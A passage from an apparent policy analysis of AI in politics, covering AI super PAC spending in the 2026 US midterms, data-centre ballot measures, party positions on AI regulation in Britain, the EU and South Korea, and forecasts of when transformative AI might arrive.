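The attack seemed to help Bores at first. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had not been close to the front of a crowded field, and that becoming the industry's first enemy boosted his campaign. On 22 June 2026, the day before the vote, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto industry's methods didn't work for AI.

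Bores lost the next day, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent just over $8 million against him, and Public First about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about 42 per cent of their spending on all primaries.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a defeat for it. The result also doesn't show that the attacks on Bores worked, because he had started well behind and the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him. He might have lost without either network, or lost by more without Public First. Leading the Future could still claim that a well-known author of an AI safety law had run for Congress and failed, which might discourage other state legislators from writing one.

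Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said that Public First had wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation. He also told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either network's strategy a complete success or failure. By then AI groups had spent money in 35 elections, and the two sides had opposed each other only in New York's. Carson said after the defeat that he was eager for another expensive fight, including in Colorado, according to a news report republished by Encode AI.

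Leading the Future won the Bores race, but the win seems to have lost it a large donation. Brockman had already given the network $25 million in 2026 and planned to give another $25 million, but he backed out after what NDTV Profit calls massive pushback from OpenAI employees over the race. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* also reports the withdrawal and dates it to September, but does not mention the employees. If the employees' objections were the reason, the network lost more money because of its $8 million campaign than it spent on it.

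Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only Democratic donor the network had named, left as well. In mid-October he said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again, and he began working separately to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The campaign against Bores may have frightened some politicians, but it also gave safety advocates a shared cause.

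### The November results

According to NDTV Profit, 10 of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First supported won, as did 41 of the 48 that Leading the Future supported. News organisations had not yet called two of Leading the Future's other races, including that of Cindy Hyde-Smith, a Republican senator from Mississippi.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future. So the network that wanted stricter rules outspent the one that wanted lighter rules, despite starting later. Stan gives a much lower total of $79 million for all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own figures probably include other activities, and Leading the Future also spent on state elections.

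Public First's best-known winners were two Democratic state legislators who had written AI laws. Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, won a House seat after Public First transferred $3 million to a committee that supported him. Manny Rutinel, the author of Colorado's AI law, beat the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans after the Public First network spent $600,000 against Evans. You Can Push Back, a group funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen but focused mainly on regulating AI, also spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary.

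Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, defeat Nida Allam, a progressive challenger, in the March primary. Foushee was a less obvious choice for a group that wants stricter AI rules, but it evidently preferred an established member who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI to a newcomer from the wing of the party most hostile to the AI industry.

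Public First also helped some Republicans. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, won her race. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska senator, received $263,000 of support in his primary and kept his seat. Rhett Marques received $960,000 in his Alabama primary but lost in November to the Democrat Shomari Figures.

Leading the Future supported Republicans including Steinmann, Gober and Hyde-Smith, and Democrats including Jared Moskowitz of Florida and Jimmy Panetta of California. Many of the candidates it supported were in safe seats and had little record on AI, according to NDTV Profit. That fits a strategy of building relationships with future members of Congress better than a strategy of rewarding candidates who already agree with the group.

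### Why the win rates say little about influence

The two networks' results give these win rates:

Public First: 10/17 = 59%

Leading the Future: 41/48 = 85%

If Leading the Future won both uncalled races, its win rate would be 90 per cent. But a network can raise its win rate by supporting people who are almost certain to win, so this would not show that its money was more effective, let alone that voters preferred its policies.

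Suppose a network supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have an even chance, and its money has no effect. It should expect 38 wins from the first group and 4 from the second, or 42 out of 48. That is a win rate of 88 per cent, slightly better than Leading the Future had at the time of the count. Another network with 4 candidates at 95 per cent and 13 at even odds should expect about 10 wins out of 17, which is what Public First got. The groups and odds are invented, but they show that both records could occur without either network changing any result.

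Fairshake won mostly in races where its candidate was the favourite. Its spokesman claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separated the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Fairshake spent $154.5 million, about half of it supporting candidates who lost.

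Win rates also leave out some of what donors care about most. Leading the Future's 41 wins don't include its campaign against Bores, because it was opposing a candidate rather than supporting one. A win also doesn't show that the candidate will vote as the donor hopes. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who became governor-elect of Florida, and he then publicly supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI.

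A better measure of influence would be how much the money raised candidates' win rates or changed their votes in Congress, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Close races are still more useful to study, because money could plausibly have changed the result.

### What happened in the close races

Crypto and AI groups supported the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races that news organisations had called by the morning after the election, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White counts a race as competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or leaning towards one party (*Election results*).

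Her count is a useful correction to the 85 per cent figure, but it includes crypto money as well as spending by the AI groups. In the races she counted, $74.7 million went to the losing side and $28.3 million to the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing side's total was crypto money spent against Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won Ohio's Senate seat. Without Ohio, more money went to winners than to losers.

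White's figures for the nine lost races add up to only about $7 million from AI groups. In her account, three of the nine, including Ohio, had crypto money but no AI money. The AI money also came from groups with different aims. Public First's support for Marques counts as a loss for "AI", although Leading the Future is unlikely to have regretted the result. Rutinel's win counts as a success, though White acknowledges that only one side of the industry would celebrate it.

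The following table separates the two networks. It covers seven races that White or Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, treated as competitive:

| Race | Candidate supported | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham, Republican | Leading the Future and a linked group | $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana District 1 | Aaron Flint, Republican | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost |
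| North Carolina District 1 | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida District 25 | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Leading the Future | Over $300,000, in the primary | Won |
| Colorado District 8 | Manny Rutinel, Democrat | Public First | $600,000, against his opponent | Won |
| Alabama District 2 | Rhett Marques, Republican | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
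| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts, Republican | Public First | $263,000, in the primary | Won |

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won one of four races, and those backed by Public First won two of three. But both Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, so the results match the candidates' parties more closely than the networks that backed them. Stan reports a similar pattern in Fortune's larger tally of close races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. Seven races are too few to rule out an effect of the money, but they give no reason to think that voters were choosing between the networks' policies.

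### How much AI groups spent on Graham

The largest general election spending was in South Carolina, though news reports give different totals. NDTV Profit and White put it at about $4.1 million. Stan gives $4.8 million, as do Miller and colleagues. UA.News, summarising a TechCrunch report, explains that the larger figure combines spending by American Mission and Building the Future, a newer super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future. American Mission spent more than $2 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, so Building the Future must have spent most of the rest.

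The $4.8 million figure is probably more complete. The lower figure may leave out some late spending, because Building the Future supported Graham only in the last weeks of the campaign and super PACs report such spending to the Federal Election Commission as it occurs.

Trump had chosen Graham for the seat and won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet she received only 46.5 per cent of the vote. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Carson said the defeat showed "being pro-data center can't help you". The result may not show much about AI safety policy, though, because Andrews' technology programme emphasised protecting children online and keeping phones out of schools.

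### Local votes on data centres

Voters had a more direct say on data centres. On 3 November, they decided 41 local measures in 10 states and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of certain industrial projects. Most of the measures were in Ohio.

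Other counts differ mainly because they cover different periods or define the measures differently. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a count for the whole of 2026 by Ballotpedia, an election reference site. Ballotpedia found at least 50 measures. By 4 November, 47 had been decided, 46 of them in favour of greater limits. NDTV Profit refers to 43 cities that voted for restrictions. In every count, opponents of data centres won almost everywhere.

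Places that voted on data centres didn't always ban them. Many of the measures apply only to data centres above a certain size, often 25 megawatts of electricity demand, or only for a limited time, such as 180 days. Despite its headline, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) identifies only some places, at least six, that specifically voted to ban construction. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, prohibits for 10 years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

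Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters across the ballot measures opposed data centre development. Few places are that heavily Democratic, so many Republicans must have voted for the limits too. More than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions rather than elected officials. A group opposed to the data centres estimates that supporters outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

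These votes are good evidence that opposition to data centres crosses party lines, but much weaker evidence about AI safety. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed broader distrust of AI and the industry.

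### Did AI decide the election?

In the NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based the claim in its title on exit polls like this one. The Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned for a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

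The exit poll can't show that AI changed the result. Voters could call any number of issues a major factor, and many would have supported the same party anyway. The question also combined AI with data centres. Far fewer voters had named AI as a top issue in The Argument's poll five months earlier.

The Conversation's survey provides somewhat better evidence. Among people who opposed data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 per cent for the Republican. Opponents were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't establish whether people chose the Democrats because of data centres or turned against data centres because Democratic candidates did.

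The election result also had an obvious explanation unrelated to AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes. Major Republican donors with no particular interest in AI also did badly. The Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. A broad swing against Republicans would have defeated many of the AI networks' Republican candidates whatever their views on regulation.

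Data centres probably added to the swing in some of the places where companies were building them. Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres part of their campaigns. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare places with a data centre dispute and otherwise similar places without one. If Republicans lost about as much ground in each group, the exit polls would have overstated AI's importance.

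### Did the result make AI more partisan?

The campaign probably pushed the parties further apart on data centres and the technology industry. In The Conversation's survey, majorities in both parties opposed local data centres, but opposition was higher among Democrats (76 per cent) than Republicans (52 per cent). An exit poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage over Republicans on AI data centres among voters in closely contested areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). In the NBC News poll in March, by contrast, voters rated the parties almost equally on AI.

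If Democrats now own the data centre issue, they may come to own AI more generally. Winning candidates were already connecting the two. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, attacked technology leaders who build AI while warning that it could cause human extinction. Greg Casar, who had proposed a pause on frontier development, said House Democrats should prioritise protecting people from "AI billionaires". Wiener and Rutinel will also be two more prominent Democratic advocates for AI regulation in the House, and Republicans who know little about the subject may start to associate it with them.

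The donors' giving makes this association easier to draw. Miller and colleagues report that Leading the Future divides some of its money equally between the parties, but that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republicans, and the Brockmans gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. A Democrat who wants to portray the industry as a Republican interest group can point to those figures and ignore Think Big.

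Republicans may respond to the defeat by moving away from the industry, which would narrow the gap. Many of their candidates had distanced themselves from unrestricted data centre construction before election day. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's message about beating China in AI "did not resonate at all" in places where it needed to. Donalds and Ron DeSantis have shown that a Republican can support state AI rules and still win in a Republican state. But Trump continued to promote data centres after the election, so Republicans who change course may have to oppose him.

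There is much less evidence that the election divided the parties over safety tests, audits or incident reporting. Few campaigns were about these issues, and the race with the most AI money was a Democratic primary in which the winner and the runner-up both supported AI safety. Carson expects the result to make politicians in both parties more critical of technology companies by 2028. He has an interest in saying so, but Public First would have little reason to keep a Republican arm if it thought the party could not be persuaded.

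Whether the industry's donations become partisan may depend largely on whether Democrats keep accepting them. Leading the Future plans to spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance has promised to oppose candidates who take Leading the Future's support. Leading the Future has had no publicly named Democratic donor since Conway left. If Democratic candidates also start to refuse its money, the industry will have mostly Republicans left to fund, and its donations will become a clue to a candidate's party as well as their views on AI.

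## Party positions on AI safety outside the United States

American politicians disagree less about whether AI is dangerous than about how much power government should have over it, and since 2025 the president has given his party a reason to resist new rules. Other democracies help show whether AI would divide parties without those conditions. In Britain, ministers made different promises after the governing party changed, but Parliament has not yet passed a law on frontier models. In the European Parliament, the main centre-left and centre-right groups voted together to pass AI rules in 2024 and to delay some of them in 2026.

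### Britain under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government created the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. In November 2023, the government also hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, which the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) describes as the first major international summit on the safe use of AI.

Sunak's ministers were much less keen on legislation. They told a House of Commons committee that Britain did not need an AI-specific law because existing regulators could handle AI in their own sectors, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. In February 2024, however, the government said it would consider binding requirements for developers of the most powerful systems. It conceded that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced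 capabilities. The Conservatives had therefore accepted much of the case for regulating frontier models before they lost power that July.

Labour went further and promised to legislate. Its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, said the government would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. Twenty months later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* found no bill and no consultation. A witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the government had described the planned bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

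Labour originally planned a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* reports that the government postponed it to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. If this account is right, the Republican administration in Washington did more to delay the bill than the Conservative opposition did. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, went on to plan a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies were already fighting over.

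Andy Burnham, also Labour, became prime minister in July 2026. The government's AI policy update that September listed no frontier bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no movement towards one. The government had also rejected an emergency "kill switch". In October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said "We will legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that favours regulation, replied that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

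Burnham's own position changed quickly after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, in which he said attackers had used AI tools. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also wrote to him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs on 30 November. He admitted that he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the cabinet.

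Burnham now wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. He has also set up a cabinet committee on AI that he chairs. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises to pass a cyber security bill and adds £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defences and protecting public services. It asks AI companies to be transparent and accept independent evaluation, but does not commit to a law requiring either.

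The change of party in 2024 thus mattered less than one might expect from the two parties' promises. Labour kept the Conservatives' institute and also relied on companies to cooperate with it. The larger shift in a prime minister's priorities came within Labour. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* says AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham only four months earlier. Incidents seem to have moved him, as they moved Trump, towards more concern and more voluntary commitments.

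### Cross-party pressure on the British government

Much of the pressure for a British AI law comes from cross-party groups. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from different political traditions, six from each House of Parliament, called for an AI bill in September 2026. Two months later, the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session.

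The business committee's proposal is stricter than any American state's frontier law. It would create a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause high-risk training, block model releases and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee also wants compulsory safety assessments, incident reports and better protection for whistleblowers.

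Individual politicians have formed similar alliances. In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call, organised by the campaign group ControlAI, for binding rules. Its leading supporters included Des Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative environment minister. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* also reports that Jonathan Berry, AI minister under the Conservatives, wanted global rules with "tripwires" for highly powerful models.

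ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the relevant human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition is based on what a system could do, whereas Bernie Sanders's proposed pause in the United States applies above a fixed amount of computing. The government refused to support the bill but was exploring narrower measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without government support.

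Ed Davey, who leads the centrist Liberal Democrats, planned to use his party conference that month to call for a treaty pausing superintelligent AI and an international agency to enforce it. Some British Conservatives are also sympathetic to a pause, whereas its best-known supporters in the US Congress are on the left.

Conservatives do not all agree, though. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, opposing a single AI regulator in a House of Lords debate. Lord Holmes, a Conservative who wants an AI bill, had secured the debate. Harper preferred existing regulators to apply common principles while weighing their duties to promote growth and innovation. He and Holmes disagreed about the form of regulation, which is also where American state legislators differed most in 2021, but the two men belonged to the same party.

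This is reasonable evidence that support for AI safety policy crosses party lines in Britain, but it can't show how much the parties differ. Parliament has not held a recorded vote on a frontier bill. Committees usually seek conclusions all their members can accept. The 100 or so supporters of ControlAI's campaign were only about 7 per cent of MPs and peers. A government bill that imposed real costs on companies might reveal divisions that calls for action do not.

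Labour also has a majority in the Commons, so it can legislate without the other main party's agreement, unlike supporters of a safety law in the US Congress. The absence of a British law therefore mostly reflects the government's own priorities.

### How the European Parliament voted

The European Union passed a comprehensive AI law while Britain was still promising a much narrower one. The EU's AI Act regulates risky uses of AI, restricts police use of biometric identification, bans a few practices such as social scoring, and imposes some safeguards on general-purpose models. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. In June 2026 the Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, for amendments that delayed duties on high-risk systems and banned AI tools for making fake nude images.

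Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in political groups that bring together similar parties from different countries. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* and HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* give these results, as shares of the members who voted or abstained:

| Political group | Position | For the AI Act, 2024 | For the amendments, 2026 | Against the amendments | Abstained on the amendments |
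|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Left and far left | 14% | 20% | 76% | 5% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens and regionalists | 91% | 76% | 4% | 20% |
| Socialists and Democrats | Centre-left | 99% | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 90% | 84% | 0% | 16% |
| European People's Party | Centre-right | 97% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | Right | 64% | 17% | 0% | 83% |
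| Identity and Democracy | Far right | 77% | – | – | – |
| Patriots for Europe | Far right | – | 26% | 8% | 66% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Far right | – | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The far-right groups differ between the votes because their parties regrouped after the European elections of June 2024.

The 2024 vote did not follow a left-right line. The Left was the only group with a majority against the act, while most members of both groups to the right of the European People's Party supported it. The party gap can be adapted to compare the three groups on the left with the three on the right, leaving out Renew and members without a group:

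| 191/223 − 232/270 | = | 85.7% − 85.9% | = less than 1 point

In 2026, with four groups on the right, the gap was larger:

| 157/216 − 200/342 | = | 72.7% − 58.5% | = 14.2 points

The left supported easing the AI Act's rules more than the right did, mainly because many right-wing members abstained because they wanted to ease them further. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Renew, the Conservatives and Reformists, and both far-right groups thought the amendments did too little to simplify the law. The Greens and The Left objected to reopening the Act at all but welcomed the ban on fake nudes, which may help to explain why most Greens voted in favour.

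The left and right in the European Parliament disagree about how heavily to regulate AI, but the Parliament's votes partly hide this. Someone who looked only at the yes votes would be wrong about which side wants heavier regulation. The two largest groups supported the same compromise, and many of those who refused to support it did so from opposite sides.

### National and institutional divisions

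Nationality mattered too, especially in the vote on the 2026 amendments. Only 10 per cent of French MEPs supported them and 78 per cent abstained, although 89 per cent had voted for the AI Act. Support among Czech MEPs rose from 55 per cent for the act to 89 per cent for the amendments.

Some of the French abstentions came from the far right, which has many French members. But *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the French members of Renew and the Socialists also largely abstained. Each of those groups had only 11 abstentions, so French members may account for most of them. National delegations can therefore break with their groups, but the reversals between the two votes make it hard to sort countries into permanent supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

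The disagreement between the EU's institutions was narrower. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, and the Parliament both wanted to delay the duties for high-risk AI systems. The Commission wanted to give companies until February 2027 to adjust to rules on watermarking AI-generated content, while the Parliament wanted November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons.

Negotiations between the institutions reduced support for the package in the Parliament. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 23 abstentions in the March 2026 vote on Parliament's negotiating position and 174 in the vote on the final text. The Conservatives and Reformists said in the ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe’s innovators* that they had supported an earlier version "with clear reservations",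 but they abstained on the final one. The Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, adopted the law on 29 June, according to its *Voting result* (2026).

Objections from the right also don't always reflect opposition to regulation. In 2024 Markus Buchheit, an MEP from the far-right Alternative for Germany, said his party supported regulating AI in principle but thought individual countries should do it, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). American Republicans who defended state AI laws against Congress made a similar argument. In both cases, a vote about which level of government should regulate AI could be mistaken for a vote about whether to regulate it at all.

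The European votes are weaker evidence of views on AI safety policy than their margins suggest. The safeguards for general-purpose models were one part of a long law, most of which concerns discrimination, policing and consumer rights. The duties that the Parliament delayed in 2026 apply to sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, rather than to the development of frontier models, so an MEP could reasonably want both more time for employers and strict tests for the most powerful models.

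### South Korea's law and its change of government

South Korea's politics are at least as polarised as America's, but its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously on 26 December 2024. Less than two weeks earlier, it had impeached the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, for declaring martial law. The act promotes the AI industry, but it also requires developers to assess and manage the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing.

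Lee Jae-myung of the liberal Democratic Party won South Korea's presidency in June 2025, and the country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The law therefore survived a change of party, whereas Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. This is partly because a president can revoke an order alone, while repealing a law requires a vote in the legislature. Combining safety duties with help for industry probably also made the Korean law easier for both parties to support.

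### What citizens want in seven countries

Voters outside the United States also seem to care about safety whatever their politics. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. On average, people in every country agreed that AI requires regulation. The overall mean was 5.28 on a 7-point scale, and country means ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

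Lundgren and Tallberg then showed each person nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

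People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. This understates the preference, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same aim and it could not affect the choice. In the other 57 per cent, the gap must have been roughly:

12 / 0.57 = 21 points

People chose safety about 61 per cent of the time when the alternative was innovation. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. People also preferred government control to company control and international rules to national ones, but these preferences were only about a quarter as strong.

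Lundgren and Tallberg found that left-right ideology affected neither people's support for AI regulation nor the kind they preferred, although the researchers had expected people on the left to favor government control more. People's views did depend on how risky and unpredictable they thought AI was, and on whether they expected it to affect them badly.

This result is weaker evidence about parties than it seems. The researchers measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government, and did not compare parties' voters. They also combined all seven countries for this analysis, so the average could hide a moderate division in one of them. "Safety" in the abstract also appeals to respondents abroad for the same reasons it does in American polls.

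A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), modelled answers from a telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023. It estimated that 94 per cent of people who intended to vote for parties on the left wanted legal requirements for AI, compared with 88 per cent on the right and 84 per cent of everyone else, including non-voters. The gap between left and right is small compared with the overall level of support, though these figures don't show any differences among the parties on each side.

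Voting intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements among Germans who saw AI as a risk, but not among those who saw it as an opportunity. People may start to rely on their party's view once a technology worries them. But Cremaschi and colleagues did not test party cues, so their data can't show whether the parties influenced anyone. Germans on the left may simply have been more willing to support regulation of any kind.

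Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Politicians tend to come from this group, which could be one reason governments of different parties have been slower to regulate than their voters would like.

### Why the patterns differ

Electoral systems explain some of the contrast. European elections use proportional representation, which gives seats to many parties. A party can therefore attack a compromise from the left or right without joining its main rival. Majorities also form separately for each law, and no group has to oppose a bill to deny a president a victory. In a two-party legislature, members who dislike a compromise for opposite reasons more often belong to the same party as one of its main sponsors.

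But two-party competition doesn't make AI safety partisan by itself. Britain elects its MPs in single-member districts, as the United States does, and support there for an AI safety law crosses party lines. South Korea elects most of its legislators the same way, and two large, hostile parties dominate its assembly. How leaders treat the issue may matter more. Sunak, Burnham and Davey all treated severe risks from AI as a reason for government to act, so British voters have had little reason to link AI safety with one party.

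General attitudes to regulation are also only part of the explanation. The European People's Party is willing to regulate business, since 97 per cent of its voting members supported the AI Act. But in November 2025 it joined the groups to its right in voting, 382 to 249, to weaken rules on companies' environmental and human rights duties, according to Brussels Signal's *EPP joins new right wing majority in European Parliament say Patriots* (2025). Seven months later, it passed the AI amendments with the centre-left instead. The European right can therefore unite against regulation, but it had not done so on AI.

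That could change if the centre-right sees the AI Act mainly as red tape. The Conservatives and Reformists already describe it that way, and say they want to shift the European People's Party's position on economic policy as they did on migration. Rules on dangerous models could then become part of a wider fight over deregulation, even if few politicians change their minds about the danger.

Having a domestic AI industry probably affects how much a government regulates more than it affects which party does the regulating. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people in five of the seven countries favoured international rules over national ones. The exceptions were the two countries competing for the lead in AI: the United States, where people had no clear preference, and China, where they preferred national rules.

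Britain has a different reason for caution, because it depends on American companies for access to models. As of September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, had backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for compulsory tests of frontier models before release, but Britain had not signed it. Darren Jones, a former Labour cabinet minister, urged Burnham to sign. According to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, Jones thought the government was reluctant partly because the AI Security Institute's special access gave it a reason to stay aligned with Washington. A Conservative prime minister would depend on the same companies, so a change of party would not remove this obstacle to a British law.

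## Choosing a government when transformative AI may arrive during its term

Some people who fear severe harm from AI think that Americans should choose their next president largely with AI in mind. They argue as follows:

1. Transformative AI may arrive during a particular presidential term.
2. The president at the time could make the outcome much better or much worse.
3. The candidates would act differently from each other.
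4. The election for that term therefore matters unusually much.

Each step of the argument is a matter of degree, so someone who puts the chance of transformative AI during the term at 2 per cent, or who expects both candidates to do much the same, can accept the reasoning and still conclude that AI should count for little in their vote. The argument could apply to other countries' elections too, but the debate is mostly about the US presidency because a British prime minister, for example, has little direct power over developers based in the United States.

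### When transformative AI might arrive

Trump's term ends in January 2029 and the next one in January 2033. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI overtakes people at nearly all mental work around the end of 2027. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, had between 1,800 and 1,900 people forecasting each of two questions about general AI in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting events, for its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their dates fall in very different presidential terms:

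| Forecaster | Event | Date | Presidential term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project (scenario) | AI surpasses people at nearly all mental work | About the end of 2027 | 2025 to 2029 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | 2025 to 2029 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | 2029 to 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 | 2045 to 2049 |
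| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Artificial general intelligence, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2049 to 2053 |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could transform society well before it passed that very demanding test, and it might pass Metaculus's easier one without changing much. *AI 2027* is also a scenario rather than a median forecast, and some of its authors already expected later dates when they published it.

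A voter needs to know the chance that transformative AI will arrive within one term, which a median date doesn't give. Metaculus's median of October 2032 means roughly a 50 per cent chance by then, but that includes the years before the next president takes office in January 2029. If those years accounted for 20 percentage points, the next term would have about 30. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that general AI would arrive before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did, which implies roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050. Spread evenly over the years from 2026, that is about 7 per cent for each four-year term. The choice between these forecasts therefore changes the importance of the 2028 election by a factor of more than four.

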